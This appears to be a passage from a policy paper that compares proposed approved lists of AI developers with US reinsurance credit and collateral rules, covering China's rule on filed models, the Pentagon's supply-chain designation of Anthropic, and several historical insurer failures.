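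If the minimum applies only to the second company, the developer knows that company must meet it and can spend less on safety itself. The developer's cut can be larger than the second company's increase, which makes the final product less safe than with no rule. In the model, this happens when the minimum is weak, meaning no higher than the level the companies would have reached without it. Well-chosen minimums for both companies avoid the problem, and in some cases improve safety and performance while leaving both companies better off.

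These results come from game theory and do not measure the effect of any actual law. They do not directly cover accredited procurement. But an approved list also sets a minimum standard for the developer, so it should be less vulnerable to this problem if its entry criteria are demanding enough.

### China's rule on filed models

China has come closest to a general rule of this kind. In February 2024, its cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*. Clause 6(a) required a company that based its service on another company's foundation model to use one that was on file with the authorities.

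The requirement applied to companies offering generative AI services to the public in mainland China, including through programming interfaces. It did not cover a factory that used a model only internally. A provider assessed its service, or hired someone else to assess it, and submitted a report to the authorities. This filing served as approval.

The document was influential, though it was not a statute. According to SESEC, it set the standard for the security assessment that China's 2023 interim measures require. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* compares it to provisional rules that companies widely follow because regulators favour them.

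The 2024 clause is missing from the newer national standard on the same subject, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. This standard only recommends that providers disclose which foundation model they use, and its assessment guide makes checking this optional. The new standard still supports the filing system, so officials may continue to expect providers to use filed models in practice.

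China's approval also tests for different dangers than the ones most supporters of frontier licensing worry about. The State Administration for Market Regulation lists 31 risks, including incitement against the state, discrimination and breaches of intellectual property. None specifically covers a model's ability to hack or to help make weapons. The 2024 document told providers to watch for systems that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware and biological weapons, but the newer standard drops that passage too.

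A model passes if at least 90% of its sampled answers are free of the listed risks. That standard may be tolerable for rude answers, but it would be very poor for instructions on making a virus. If Kenya accepted Chinese filings, it would mostly be accepting China's judgement of what models may tell the public.

There is little evidence of how well the rule worked. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), Georgetown University's English translation of the newer standard, says in its editorial comments that it is unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition among Chinese companies. The 2024 clause shows that a large country was willing to require services to use an approved model, but not that this requirement made models safer.

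### Government purchasing in the United States

A government is also a large deployer, and it can set conditions for its own purchases without regulating private buyers. President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies put these principles into their contracts, and there is no central list of approved models. Vendors can show compliance by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions or evaluations. Reddy mentions the order as part of a move away from earlier requirements on bias and civil rights. There is little public evidence on whether the order has changed how developers train models.

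The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic provides better evidence. Anthropic insisted on contractual limits on how the government could use its models because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the government designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The designation let the government forbid contractors to use Anthropic's products.

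In August a federal judge in California ruled against one of the two designations. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports the majority's view that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The dissenting judge said the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026). By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the appeals court's ruling.

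The surviving designation applies to the Defense Department and to contractors in their work for it, but not to the rest of the federal government. It is the opposite of an approved list, because every supplier is acceptable until the department excludes it. It has worked as a means of exclusion, since the department began removing Anthropic's Claude models from its systems earlier in the year, and contractors that rely on them face legal risk and disruption.

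The Pentagon's pressure has so far failed to change Anthropic's behaviour, although the Pentagon is one of the most powerful buyers in the world. Kenya would have much less influence. But the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give up limits that it had publicly defended, and a request to report incidents would be much easier to accept.

The case also shows the risk of broad criteria. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The court found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Every developer trains its models and most can update them, so a purchasing authority could use this test to exclude almost any developer. The Pentagon also used its buying power against restrictions that a safety regulator might have welcomed. Any country that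 creates an approved list should therefore write narrow criteria and let developers appeal.

Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would restrict AI models based on their country of origin. MeriTalk reports that he introduced it on 1 October with Representative Nick LaLota and that the House referred it to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee. The bill would directly bind federal agencies and indirectly bind the companies that sell them software. A Chinese open-weight model would be barred even if it passed every safety test, while a dangerous American model would be unaffected.

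The bill is not law, so there is no evidence of its effect, but it would probably put pressure mainly on software companies. A company that sells the same accounting program to agencies and private businesses would have to replace the Chinese model or maintain two versions, and many would probably replace it for everyone. This might hardly affect the Chinese developer, because it gives the weights away and may never have earned anything from those users.

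## How American regulators reach foreign reinsurers through their customers

A purchasing rule has more force over a supplier that earns a lot from the customers the rule covers, and foreign reinsurers earn a lot from American insurers. In 2013 they collected about $28.4 billion in premiums for property and casualty reinsurance, excluding business between companies in the same group, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *The Breadth and Scope of the Global Reinsurance Market* (2014). American states influence these reinsurers through the regulatory accounts of their American customers, and this has changed what the reinsurers do. The NAIC's *U.S. Reinsurance Collateral White Paper* (2006) reports that by the end of 2004, reinsurers without the necessary licence, most of them foreign, had put up $127.4 billion in collateral, meaning assets or bank guarantees that pay the insurer if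 the reinsurer doesn't.

### What the accounts do

An insurer's main liability is its reserves, the money it expects to need for claims. Its surplus is its assets minus its liabilities. If the surplus gets too small, the regulator can intervene and eventually take over the company.

An insurer that buys reinsurance still owes its policyholders the full amount, so reinsurance alone would not reduce its liabilities. Credit for reinsurance is the regulator's permission to count the reinsurance as reducing them.

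Suppose an insurer has assets of $120 million and reserves of $100 million, which gives it a surplus of $20 million. It pays a reinsurer $40 million to take on $40 million of the reserves. (A real price would also reflect commissions, profit and the interest the reinsurer can earn before it pays claims.) The insurer now has assets of $80 million. With full credit for the reinsurance, its reserves fall to $60 million and its surplus is still $20 million. With no credit, its reserves stay at $100 million, so it is $20 million short and looks insolvent to its regulator, even though it has bought the same protection.

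Now suppose the reinsurer's rating requires 20% collateral. It needs to post $8 million, a fifth of $40 million, for the insurer to get full credit. If it posts only $4 million, the credit halves to $20 million and the insurer's surplus falls to zero.

| Case | Assets | Reserves after credit | Surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before buying reinsurance | $120m | $100m | $20m |
| Full credit | $80m | $60m | $20m |
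| No credit | $80m | $100m | −$20m |
| 20% collateral required, $4m posted | $80m | $80m | $0 |
| 100% collateral required, $4m posted | $80m | $96m | −$16m |

This proportional rule comes from the NAIC's *Credit for Reinsurance Model Law* (2019), no. 785. A model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, and the Mississippi Legislature's version is in *House Bill 408* (2020). If a rated reinsurer posts too little, the state's insurance commissioner must cut the credit by an amount "proportionate to the deficiency". If the reinsurer posts half of what it should, the insurer loses half its credit, as in the example. The commissioner can cut the credit further if there is a material risk that the reinsurer won't pay in full.

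The percentages are in the accompanying model regulation, no. 786, included in the New Mexico Office of Superintendent of Insurance's *Exhibits to Staff's Written Comments* (2022). An accounting form from the Virginia Division of Legislative Services uses the same calculation, dividing the collateral provided by the collateral required and capping the result at 100%.

The proportional rule gives insurers a strong reason to insist on collateral, because at a 20% requirement each missing dollar of collateral reduces the insurer's credit by five dollars. The regulation also requires contracts with rated reinsurers to make them post enough collateral for the insurer to avoid a penalty. The insurer in the example could therefore demand the missing $4 million.

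If a reinsurer has no rating or other special status, the insurer gets full credit only if the reinsurer posts collateral for everything it owes. The insurer gets one dollar of credit for each dollar of collateral, so the $4 million in the last row provides only $4 million of credit.

According to the NAIC's white paper, an American insurer can buy from any reinsurer in the world if it is willing to do without the credit. An insurer with a large surplus might do that for a small contract. Accredited procurement is stricter, because it doesn't give a hospital that choice.

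### Full collateral

The NAIC began discussing reinsurance seriously in the late 1940s. Responses to its questionnaire from 46 states and territories showed that they treated reinsurance very differently. It took more than thirty years to reach agreement, and the NAIC adopted its first model law on reinsurance in June 1984. According to the Federal Insurance Office, every state eventually had a law based on that model, which required foreign reinsurers to post 100% collateral for their customers to get credit for the reinsurance.

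Reinsurers commonly post collateral through a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay the insurer on demand whether or not the reinsurer agrees. They can also put assets in a trust or let the insurer hold back part of the premium. A reinsurer with many American customers can set up a single trust for all of them, provided the trust holds at least $20 million more than the reinsurer owes them. Regulators attached further conditions to these shared trusts, including quarterly financial reports, audited accounts and submission to examination. A rule for insurers thus led regulators to supervise some reinsurers fairly closely.

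Full collateral was attractive because it meant a regulator in Ohio did not need to know how Bermuda supervised its reinsurers. If the money was already in an American bank, differences between the two countries' rules and accounting mattered much less.

American regulators considered keeping an approved list of foreign reinsurers instead, but decided against it. In the mid-1980s they thought they knew too little about foreign regulation and accounts to reduce collateral for any applicant, whatever information it supplied. In 2003 an NAIC task force unanimously rejected a similar proposal. These were experienced officials overseeing an industry that sells promises to pay money, and they still did not trust themselves to keep such a list. A country that wants an approved list of AI developers would be starting with a step that insurance regulators put off for a quarter of a century.

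Foreign reinsurers had two main complaints. The first was the cost of letters of credit. Anecdotal reports put it at 0.4% to 0.6% of the amount guaranteed, and the insurers that bought the reinsurance ended up paying it. The second was that foreign reinsurers had to post collateral for everything they owed, even if they had passed much of the risk on to other reinsurers. Licensed American reinsurers could subtract whatever they had passed on to reinsurers that met the same rules.

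A foreign group could avoid collateral by opening an American subsidiary and getting it licensed, and many did. The Reinsurance Association of America, a trade body, estimated that reinsurers based in the United States had 51.8% of the American market in 2004. Excluding the American subsidiaries of foreign groups, the share was 15.2%, so foreign-owned companies that had accepted direct licensing held more than a third of the market. Foreign reinsurers could choose between the indirect method and a direct licence, and the cost of collateral was a reason to choose the licence.

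### The 2011 scale

On 6 November 2011 the NAIC voted unanimously to let financially strong foreign reinsurers post less collateral, as Insurance Journal (2011) reported. Under the revised model rules, a reinsurer can apply to a state to become a "certified reinsurer". The state gives it one of six ratings, which determines how much collateral it must post.

| State's rating | Collateral required | A.M. Best | Standard & Poor's | Moody's |
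| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure-1 | 0% | A++ | AAA | Aaa |
| Secure-2 | 10% | A+ | AA+ to AA− | Aa1 to Aa3 |
| Secure-3 | 20% | A | A+ or A | A1 or A2 |
| Secure-4 | 50% | A− | A− | A3 |
| Secure-5 | 75% | B++ or B+ | BBB+ to BBB− | Baa1 to Baa3 |
| Vulnerable-6 | 100% | B or lower | BB+ or lower | Ba1 or lower |

The last three columns show private rating agencies' grades for financial strength. A reinsurer needs grades from at least two agencies, and the lowest one determines the best rating the state can give. The state can choose a worse rating after looking at the reinsurer's accounts, its treatment of customers and any action by other regulators. The reinsurer must also have at least $250 million of capital and surplus and be based in a country whose supervision the state accepts.

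Reinsurers that pay slowly have to post more collateral. The state must move a reinsurer down at least one level if its undisputed bills more than 90 days old exceed $50 million in total, or if more than 15% of its customers are each owed over $100,000 on such bills. A regulator can check this from the accounts that insurers file, so the customers provide evidence about their supplier.

If a reinsurer's rating falls, it has to post more collateral for all the business it has taken on as a certified reinsurer, but if its rating rises, the lower requirement covers only new business. This is sensible because an insurer that bought reinsurance from a weak company ten years ago may still be waiting for the claims.

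Guy Carpenter's *US Credit for Reinsurance Requirements*, a guide the reinsurance broker published in 2023, found that no certified reinsurer had received the top rating, so all of them still had to post at least 10% collateral.

Under the collateral scale, a reinsurer's financial strength directly affected its costs, which it had not done when full collateral was required. The scale also made the states depend on rating agencies, which may be paid by the companies they assess, as may the private evaluators in the American AI bills. The rating agencies could at least check their ratings against a long record of company failures.

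### The category that needs no collateral

The next change came from the federal government. The Treasury Department and the US Trade Representative signed agreements with the European Union in September 2017 and the United Kingdom in December 2018 that spared well-funded European and British reinsurers from posting collateral. In return, according to the NAIC's *Project History* (2019), American reinsurers that met similar conditions would no longer have to set up a local presence in the EU or post collateral there.

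States had five years to change their laws. The NAIC (2021) described the revisions to its model legislation as a way to carry out the agreements. States had little choice about adopting the revisions. According to the Washington State Legislature, from September 2022 the federal government could override state laws that treated qualifying foreign reinsurers worse than licensed American insurers, and states that did not adopt the revisions would also lose their NAIC accreditation.

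The NAIC's 2019 revisions call the accepted countries "reciprocal jurisdictions". These include the EU's members and the United Kingdom, as well as Bermuda, Japan and Switzerland, which the NAIC accepted through its own process. A reinsurer licensed and based in one of them needs no collateral if it meets two financial conditions.

The first is the same $250 million minimum as for certified reinsurers. The second is a solvency ratio, which depends on where the reinsurer is based. A European or British reinsurer needs 100% of its solvency capital requirement, the amount set under European rules to survive a loss expected only once in 200 years. An American reinsurer that uses this category needs 300% of the "authorized control level", the point at which its regulator may take control of the company. For reinsurers based in Bermuda, Japan or Switzerland, the state commissioner chooses an effective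 measure after consulting the country concerned.

The reinsurer's home supervisor must confirm every year that the reinsurer meets these conditions. The reinsurer must pay claims promptly, accept the authority of the state's courts and warn the commissioner if it falls below the minimums. If it resists a final judgment that is enforceable where it was issued, it must post 100% collateral for that contract.

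The procedure for removing a reinsurer is more detailed than anything in the AI proposals. The commissioner first tells the insurer, the reinsurer and the home supervisor what is wrong. The reinsurer normally has 30 days to submit a plan and 90 days to fix the problem. After that, a suspension removes credit only for contracts signed, amended or renewed later, while a revocation also removes it for existing ones unless the reinsurer posts collateral. Kenya could copy this procedure almost word for word for its approved list, adding a faster route for a model that is actively dangerous.

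Under "passporting", a reinsurer can qualify in one American state, and other states may then rely on that state's review. A group of African countries could do the same, with one office examining a developer's documents and the others accepting its decision.

The bargain behind the 2019 category would be harder to copy. The United States and the EU both gained from accepting each other's supervision because each had reinsurers that wanted to sell in the other's market, but Kenya has nothing similar to offer the United States.

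### Surplus lines

American states have a similar rule for some insurance that businesses and households buy directly. The owner of a fireworks factory or a house on an eroding cliff may find that no licensed insurer will cover it. A specially licensed broker can then arrange coverage with an unlicensed insurer, in what the industry calls the surplus lines market.

The broker usually has to try the licensed market first, and in many states must collect several refusals. It can then use only eligible insurers. Under the Nonadmitted and Reinsurance Reform Act of 2010, an American insurer is generally eligible if its home state has authorised it to sell that kind of insurance and it has at least $15 million of capital and surplus, or more if the state's own minimum is higher. The NAIC keeps a list of foreign insurers, and a state cannot stop a broker from using an insurer on it. Only the policyholder's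 home state can regulate the sale.

When the insurer is abroad, the state can still fine the local broker or take away its licence. The broker also usually collects the tax on the premium. The policyholder has less protection than usual, because the state funds that pay claims when a licensed insurer fails generally do not cover surplus lines.

This is closer to accredited procurement than credit for reinsurance is, since whether the broker may make the sale at all depends on the list. In AI, the broker's equivalent would be the software company that builds a model into a product for hospitals. China's 2024 clause on filed models put a duty on roughly this kind of company. The requirement to try licensed insurers first might be useful too. A country could let a hospital use an unlisted model if no listed one did the job, for example because none handled the local language, as long as the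 supplier recorded why.

Many states let a business buy insurance from an unlicensed foreign company without a broker if the business pays the tax. Few businesses go to the trouble, but this gap in the system would be bigger in AI because signing up for a foreign chatbot takes a minute.

### The record so far

The indirect method has kept the American market open. The Reinsurance Association of America's figures imply that the share of reinsurance premiums going abroad rose from about 38% in 1997 to 48% in 2004, and its figure for 2013 was 62%. The definitions may have changed a little between the estimates, but the upward trend is clear. The share rose even though full collateral was the general rule for most of that period, so the rule was not a serious barrier to foreign reinsurers.

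American insurers needed foreign reinsurance. After Hurricane Andrew in 1992, the attacks of September 2001 and the hurricanes of 2005, investors founded new reinsurers in Bermuda, and American insurers could buy from them without waiting for a state to license them. In 2004, about 2,300 reinsurers received premiums from American insurers. An insurer that refuses to deal with one of them has many alternatives, unlike a hospital choosing a frontier model.

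Reinsurers have rarely caused their customers to fail. The rating agency A.M. Best studied the insolvencies of American property and casualty insurers from 1969 to 2002 and attributed 3.7% of them to the failure of reinsurance. The share was highest from 1984 to 1990, at 10.1%, when reinsurance was the third most common cause. A.M. Best attributed none of the 218 insolvencies between 1993 and 2002 to reinsurance failure, though about 37 had no identified cause.

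This is a good record, but it is only partly evidence for the indirect method. The figures combine licensed and unlicensed reinsurers. They count insolvent insurers rather than dollars lost, so they leave out losses that an insurer survived. According to the NAIC's white paper, uncollectible reinsurance contributed to some of the largest insolvencies, even where it was not the main cause. A.M. Best attributed the improvement after 1990 to insurers moving to stronger reinsurers, which had more capital and stricter terms. Regulation may have encouraged this, but the memory of the 1980s would have done so too.

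Better evidence comes from the failure of Legion, an American insurer that went into liquidation in 2003. Its liquidators had to collect what reinsurers owed it, and by the time of the white paper they had recovered $252 million for the Legion group, including $207 million from unlicensed reinsurers that had posted collateral. American reinsurers still owed Legion $343 million in unsecured payments on claims it had already paid, while the equivalent figure for foreign reinsurers was slightly below zero.

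Here the reinsurers that states reached through their customers paid better than those that states supervised themselves. The liquidators credited collateral, because a reinsurer gains little by delaying if the insurer can draw the money anyway. Overdue bills across the industry followed a similar pattern. Those owed by licensed reinsurers grew by half between 2002 and 2004, to $3.4 billion, while those owed by unlicensed reinsurers stayed at about $1 billion. Some licensed reinsurers said most of their overdue bills were in dispute, so the comparison is not entirely fair to them.

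The effects of lowering collateral are much less clear. All these results date from the years of full collateral, so they can't show that the 2011 scale or the 2019 category is equally safe. In 2006, liquidators predicted that reducing collateral would raise their costs and lower their recoveries, while foreign reinsurers argued that the existing rules wasted capital. Neither side could compare results before and after a reduction, because no state had yet tried the NAIC's new scale.

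The effects will also appear slowly. The 2019 category covers only contracts that the parties sign, renew or amend after a reinsurer qualifies, and some claims, such as those for asbestos, can arrive decades after an insurer sells the policy. Guy Carpenter points out that insurers may still negotiate for collateral that the law no longer requires, so the amount they hold may have fallen less than the rules allow. The rules will be properly tested only if a large reinsurer that posted no collateral fails, or if an insurer that relied heavily on several such reinsurers does.

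### What carries over to AI

The strongest results in reinsurance came from collateral, and AI has no good equivalent. A reinsurer fails mainly by not paying what it owes, and a bank can hold that money in advance. A developer could set money aside to compensate victims, but this would not recover a stolen model or stop an agent that is attacking a hospital.

Credit for reinsurance has no general counterpart in AI. It works because every insurer files accounts that its regulator can use to make relying on a weak reinsurer expensive. A bank supervisor could do something similar by making banks hold more capital when they depend on an unapproved developer. A hospital or a ministry files no such accounts, so its regulator would mostly have to choose between allowing a model and forbidding it.

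The financial conditions of 2019 are also hard to apply to AI developers, because there is no agreed numerical measure of how safe a developer is. With reinsurers, anyone can check whether a company has $250 million, and its home supervisor can calculate its solvency ratio.

The administrative parts transfer much better. In the table below, "not yet" means that governments could create a counterpart for frontier developers but haven't, and "none" means that AI has no real counterpart.

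| Part of the reinsurance system | Counterpart in AI | Does it exist? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cedent | Deployer | Yes |
| Reinsurer | Frontier developer | Yes |
| Licence for a reinsurer at home | Licence for a developer at home | Not yet in the United States or the EU |
| Supervisor in the reinsurer's home country | Regulator in the developer's home country | Partly: the EU regulates developers without licensing them |
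| Credit for reinsurance | Higher capital requirements for banks that use unapproved developers come closest | None for most deployers |
| Collateral | Money for compensation, which cannot undo the spread of a model | None for the worst harms |
| Collateral scale | A scale of safety ratings, with nothing comparable to collateral for it to set | None |
| Grades from rating agencies | Reports from outside evaluators | Partly: there are evaluators but no common scale |
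| Minimum capital and solvency ratio | An agreed measure of a developer's safety | None |
| Record of late payment | Record of safety incidents | Partly: some American states require reports |
| List of accepted countries | List of accepted foreign regulators | Not yet |
| Home supervisor's yearly confirmation | Yearly confirmation that a developer meets its home country's rules | Not yet |
| Passporting between states | One approved list for several deployer countries | Not yet |
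| Surplus lines broker | Software company that builds models into its products | Partly: China's 2024 clause put a similar duty on public services |
| Notice and 90 days to fix a problem | Notice before removal from an approved list | Not yet |

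## Whether customers check their suppliers

Credit for reinsurance works only if the insurer tells its regulator truthfully what it has bought and from whom. Most insurers do, but in several of the biggest insurance failures, the insurer had not checked its reinsurers or had bought a contract to make its finances look better than they were. Businesses that use AI may have even less reason to check their suppliers, because most of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people.

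### When a safer model isn't worth its price

Suppose a delivery company can choose between two AI models to run its booking system. The cheaper one has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $1 billion of harm, mostly to people who have never dealt with the company. The safer model removes this risk but costs $500,000 more. The accident would cost the company itself $10 million in legal expenses and lost business.

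The company's expected loss from the cheaper model is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, so it will not pay an extra $500,000 for the safer model. Society's expected loss is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million, which is twenty times that extra cost.

This can happen without anyone at the company being reckless. A manager who bought the safer model would be spending $500,000 of the owners' money to save them $100,000. The safer model would pay for itself only if the company bore at least $50 million of the harm. If it only halved the risk, that threshold would be $100 million, and a manager who thought the danger was exaggerated would put it higher.

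An approved list helps because it can deter even a company that doesn't care about other people's losses, as long as the company expects cheating to cost more than it saves. Using the cheaper model illegally would leave the company $400,000 better off, after allowing for its own $100,000 risk. If inspectors catch one cheat in ten, the fine has to exceed $4 million. A bank could pay that, but a small clinic would go bankrupt before paying it in full, so for small deployers the rule would have to rely on frequent checks or penalties for managers.

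Insurance has a milder version of the same problem. The owners of an insurer that picks a bad reinsurer can lose their whole investment but no more, so when the insurer is close to failure they have little left to protect. If it fails, state funds pay many of its policyholders and collect the money from other insurers.

### The agents who chose the reinsurers

Between 1983 and September 1987, 95 American insurers failed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Insurance Insolvencies Soaring; Early ‘80s Price-Slashing Spree Blamed*. The average had previously been about four a year. A House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell investigated some of the largest failures, including Mission Insurance and Transit Casualty, and published its findings in February 1990 as *Failed Promises*. Redman and Scudellari's *A New Look at Evaluating the Financial Condition of Property and Casualty* lists what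 the subcommittee thought these companies had in common. They had grown fast, charged too little, relied too much on reinsurance and let outside agents run much of the business. Some of their managers were incompetent or dishonest, and state regulation was inadequate.

Wolf (1989), in *Property and Casualty Insurance*, explains how this worked at Transit. Frederick Wolf testified on behalf of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, and his account relies mostly on research by the subcommittee he was addressing.

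Until the late 1970s Transit mainly insured commercial vehicles. It then moved into large liability policies for businesses, though its managers apparently knew little about them. It sold these policies through about 1,000 subagents and through managing general agents, who could issue policies in Transit's name, handle the claims and choose the reinsurers. The agents earned commission on the amount of business they wrote, while Transit bore the loss if a reinsurer couldn't pay. Between 1979 and 1984 Transit's premiums rose by 182%.

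Many of the reinsurers the agents chose were financially weak. Others could pay but refused because they believed Transit and its agents had been careless about what they insured. Transit became insolvent in December 1985, and its liquidators expected the losses to reach about $2 billion.

Transit didn't know who all its reinsurers were. Its 1983 accounts listed 450, but its receiver, the official who took over the company, found that it had done business with about 1,700. A regulator who checked every reinsurer on the list would have missed nearly three-quarters of the total.

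Mission failed in 1987, with expected losses of about $1.5 billion. It had mainly sold insurance for injuries at work before it expanded into areas where it lacked experience. Examiners found that it had lost control of its reinsurance accounts. In 1984 it made an operating loss of $88 million but still paid $13 million in dividends. Integrity Insurance, one of Mission's reinsurers, also failed, and losses on Mission's business made up about 13% of Integrity's deficit.

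People with claims against Transit and Mission turned to the state funds. By the end of 1987, the funds had charged other insurers more than $450 million for the two failures, so companies that had chosen their reinsurers carefully were paying for two that hadn't.

Both insurers were licensed, and regulators examined both every three years, but both still failed. Examiners reported no serious problems at Transit for the three years to 1980. They found several for the three years to 1983, but their report did not appear until April 1985, eight months before the company became insolvent.

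Licensing all the reinsurers might have removed some of the weak ones, but it would not have made the solvent ones pay or stopped Transit from selling policies too cheaply. Even a good licensing rule needs regulators who act on what they find. GAO reported in 1991 that state regulators had acted late in 71% of the insurer failures it examined. Wolf cites a 1988 survey in which fewer than half of 47 insurance departments examined their local companies at least every three years.

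A.M. Best's study of insolvencies found that failures like these were a small part of the total. Most insurers probably checked their reinsurers well enough, though some may just have been lucky. GAO found that in 1987 nearly 37% of 2,450 property and casualty insurers were counting on reinsurers for more than their entire surplus.

GAO's *Insurance Regulation* (1990) found that state regulators could not properly assess how reinsurance affected an insurer's finances, because companies reported it in annual totals that regulators couldn't break down. The NAIC responded by requiring more detail, including overdue payments, and in 1989 it adopted model laws on managing general agents and reinsurance brokers. The model laws were sensible because they applied to the people who chose the reinsurers.

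### Reinsurance that moved no risk

Transit's managers, at least, seem to have wanted reinsurers that would pay. Other insurers have bought reinsurance mainly to improve their accounts, and for them the ideal reinsurer was strong and asked few questions.

Suppose an insurer expects to pay $7 million in claims over the next five years and holds $7 million in reserves. It pays a reinsurer $4 million to take on these claims. At an interest rate of about 11%, the $4 million will grow to $7 million in five years. The insurer's reserves fall by $7 million and its assets by only $4 million, so its surplus rises by $3 million immediately. The deal is real reinsurance if the reinsurer loses money when the claims are larger than expected. If the insurer has secretly promised to make up any loss, the deal is closer to a loan.

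FAI, an Australian insurer, used contracts of this general kind in 1998. PropertyCasualty360's *HIH Debacle* (2003) reports that a royal commission later found FAI had set aside too little for claims and used reinsurance to hide the shortfall. FAI reported a pre-tax profit of A$8 million for the year to June 1998 when it should have reported a significant loss. Side agreements, which changed what the contracts meant in practice, helped disguise the loss.

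The false profit made FAI more attractive to HIH, a larger Australian insurer, which bought it that year for about A$300 million. HIH collapsed in March 2001 with estimated liabilities of about A$5.3 billion, according to Claims Journal's *HIH Report Cites Mismangement as Cause of Collapse* (2003). FAI's contracts were only part of the cause. The government's summary in the Australian Treasury's *Report of the HIH Royal Commission* (2003) gives the main cause as HIH's failure to provide properly for future claims. The commissioner did not think that outright fraud had brought the company down, but prosecutors did charge three former FAI executives over the reinsurance (Insurance Journal, 2003).

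A licence for reinsurers would have made no difference here. FAI's reinsurer was General & Cologne Re Australia, part of the American group Berkshire Hathaway, and it would have been near the top of almost any approved list. The trouble was in the contracts, and an inspector could have caught the deception only by finding the side agreements, which FAI had good reason to hide. FAI and HIH were also regulated insurers, and the commissioner criticised the regulators for missing the problems.

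AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, did something similar for the opposite reason, to report higher reserves after investors noticed a fall in them in late 2000. It arranged for General Re, another Berkshire Hathaway company, to appear to buy reinsurance from it, which allowed AIG to add $500 million to its reserves over two quarters. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the deal moved no real risk, and AIG secretly returned General Re's premium and paid it a $5 million fee for posing as a customer.

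AIG agreed in 2006 to pay about $1.6 billion to settle investigations into this and other matters. A jury convicted five executives over the deal in 2008, but an appeals court overturned the convictions in 2011.

Both groups had held American licences for decades. Investigators with the power to demand documents uncovered the deal in 2005. A licensing authority can have that power too, but it has to know what to ask for. State regulators afterwards required an insurer's chief executive and finance chief to attest each year that it had no side agreements that changed its reinsurance contracts. The attestation costs very little and makes it hard for executives to claim later that they didn't know. The requirement applies to customers, so the indirect method supplied part of the remedy here.

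Life insurers used reinsurance in the same way. Without reinsurance and borrowed surplus, the insurers in the Executive Life group would have been insolvent as early as 1983. Regulators took them over in 1991. Fogel (1992), in *Insurer Failures*, testified for GAO that regulators had responded too late and too weakly to four large life insurance failures, and dealings between companies in the same group were among the things they did not see clearly.

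### Buying from a company you own

An insurer has least reason to question a reinsurer when both belong to the same group. Many American life insurers buy reinsurance from a captive, a reinsurer that their own group set up. *Shadow Insurance* (Koijen and Yogo, 2016) measured how much business went to captives and similar companies, which it calls shadow reinsurers because they face lighter regulation and have no credit ratings.

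The liabilities that life insurers had passed to these companies grew from $11 billion in 2002 to $364 billion in 2012. By then, the insurers that used them together held half the market and were passing on 25 cents of every dollar they insured, up from 2 cents in 2002.

The insurer's accounts improve because it passes liabilities to a captive, which can usually assign them a lower value and hold less capital against them. The group still has to pay out on the same policies. Koijen and Yogo describe three kinds of contract that achieve this. In two of them the insurer keeps the assets, so the captive doesn't need to set up a trust fund. The insurer gets the benefit of reinsurance, though nobody outside the group provides money or takes on risk.

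Koijen and Yogo recalculated the insurers' financial strength as if they had kept the liabilities. The insurers' risk-based capital ratio, which compares their capital with the minimum for the risks they run, fell by 53 percentage points, or about three steps on a rating agency's scale. Their estimated chance of default rose by a factor of 3.5. No wave of failures has confirmed these estimates. According to Harrington (2014), an earlier version of the study suggested that life insurance insolvencies could cost as much as $70 billion.

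Life insurers replied, with some justification, that the official rules made them hold far more in reserve for some policies than they would ever need, and that captives corrected this. Koijen and Yogo accept that shadow insurance could make policies cheaper to issue and so make the market more efficient. But if the required reserves were too high, regulators could lower them openly for everyone. Letting each group set up its own reinsurer led to published capital ratios that made insurers look much safer than they were.

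The captives had licences too. States such as Vermont compete to attract captives and apply lighter rules to them. An insurer regulated in New York could therefore buy reinsurance from a sister company licensed under lighter rules elsewhere. Regulators would have caught the problem through direct licensing only if they had applied the same standards to the captive as to the insurer.

The NAIC has since tightened the rules, again mostly by regulating the buyer. A guideline that took effect in 2015 required life insurers to use high-quality assets to back a minimum share of the reserves in many captive deals, but it exempted existing ones. A model regulation followed in 2016. In 2017 states began moving to a method that sets reserves closer to the claims an insurer can expect. That method became mandatory for most new life policies in 2020 and reduced the advantage of using a captive for them.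 Koijen and Yogo's figures end before these changes, so they don't describe the current market.

### What a deployer can see

Most businesses that use AI know very little about their suppliers, whereas a life insurer knows exactly what its captive is worth. In *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, Brown (2023) shares Williams and colleagues' doubt that small companies selling AI services can deal with every risk.

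A hospital that uses software to summarise doctors' notes, for example, can check whether the summaries are accurate, how often the software breaks down and what the contract promises. But it can't see how the developer trained the underlying model, how well it guards the model against theft, or what its staff found when they tested the model's ability to hack. If the hospital sends a questionnaire, it gets only the developer's own account.

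An insurer choosing a reinsurer has much more information than a hospital trying to choose a good AI developer. The insurer can look at audited accounts, a credit rating and a record of paying claims, and it can understand all three because it is in the same business. Transit's agents had access to information like this and still chose weak reinsurers.

Companies sometimes vet suppliers seriously when their reputation is at stake. Brown gives an example from electronics. In 2021 Brazilian police found that refiners had been buying gold mined illegally on indigenous land, and some of it may have ended up in phones and games consoles. Apple responded that it had removed more than 150 smelters and refiners from its supply chain since 2009. Google pointed to its code of conduct for suppliers but ruled out using one independent audit scheme.

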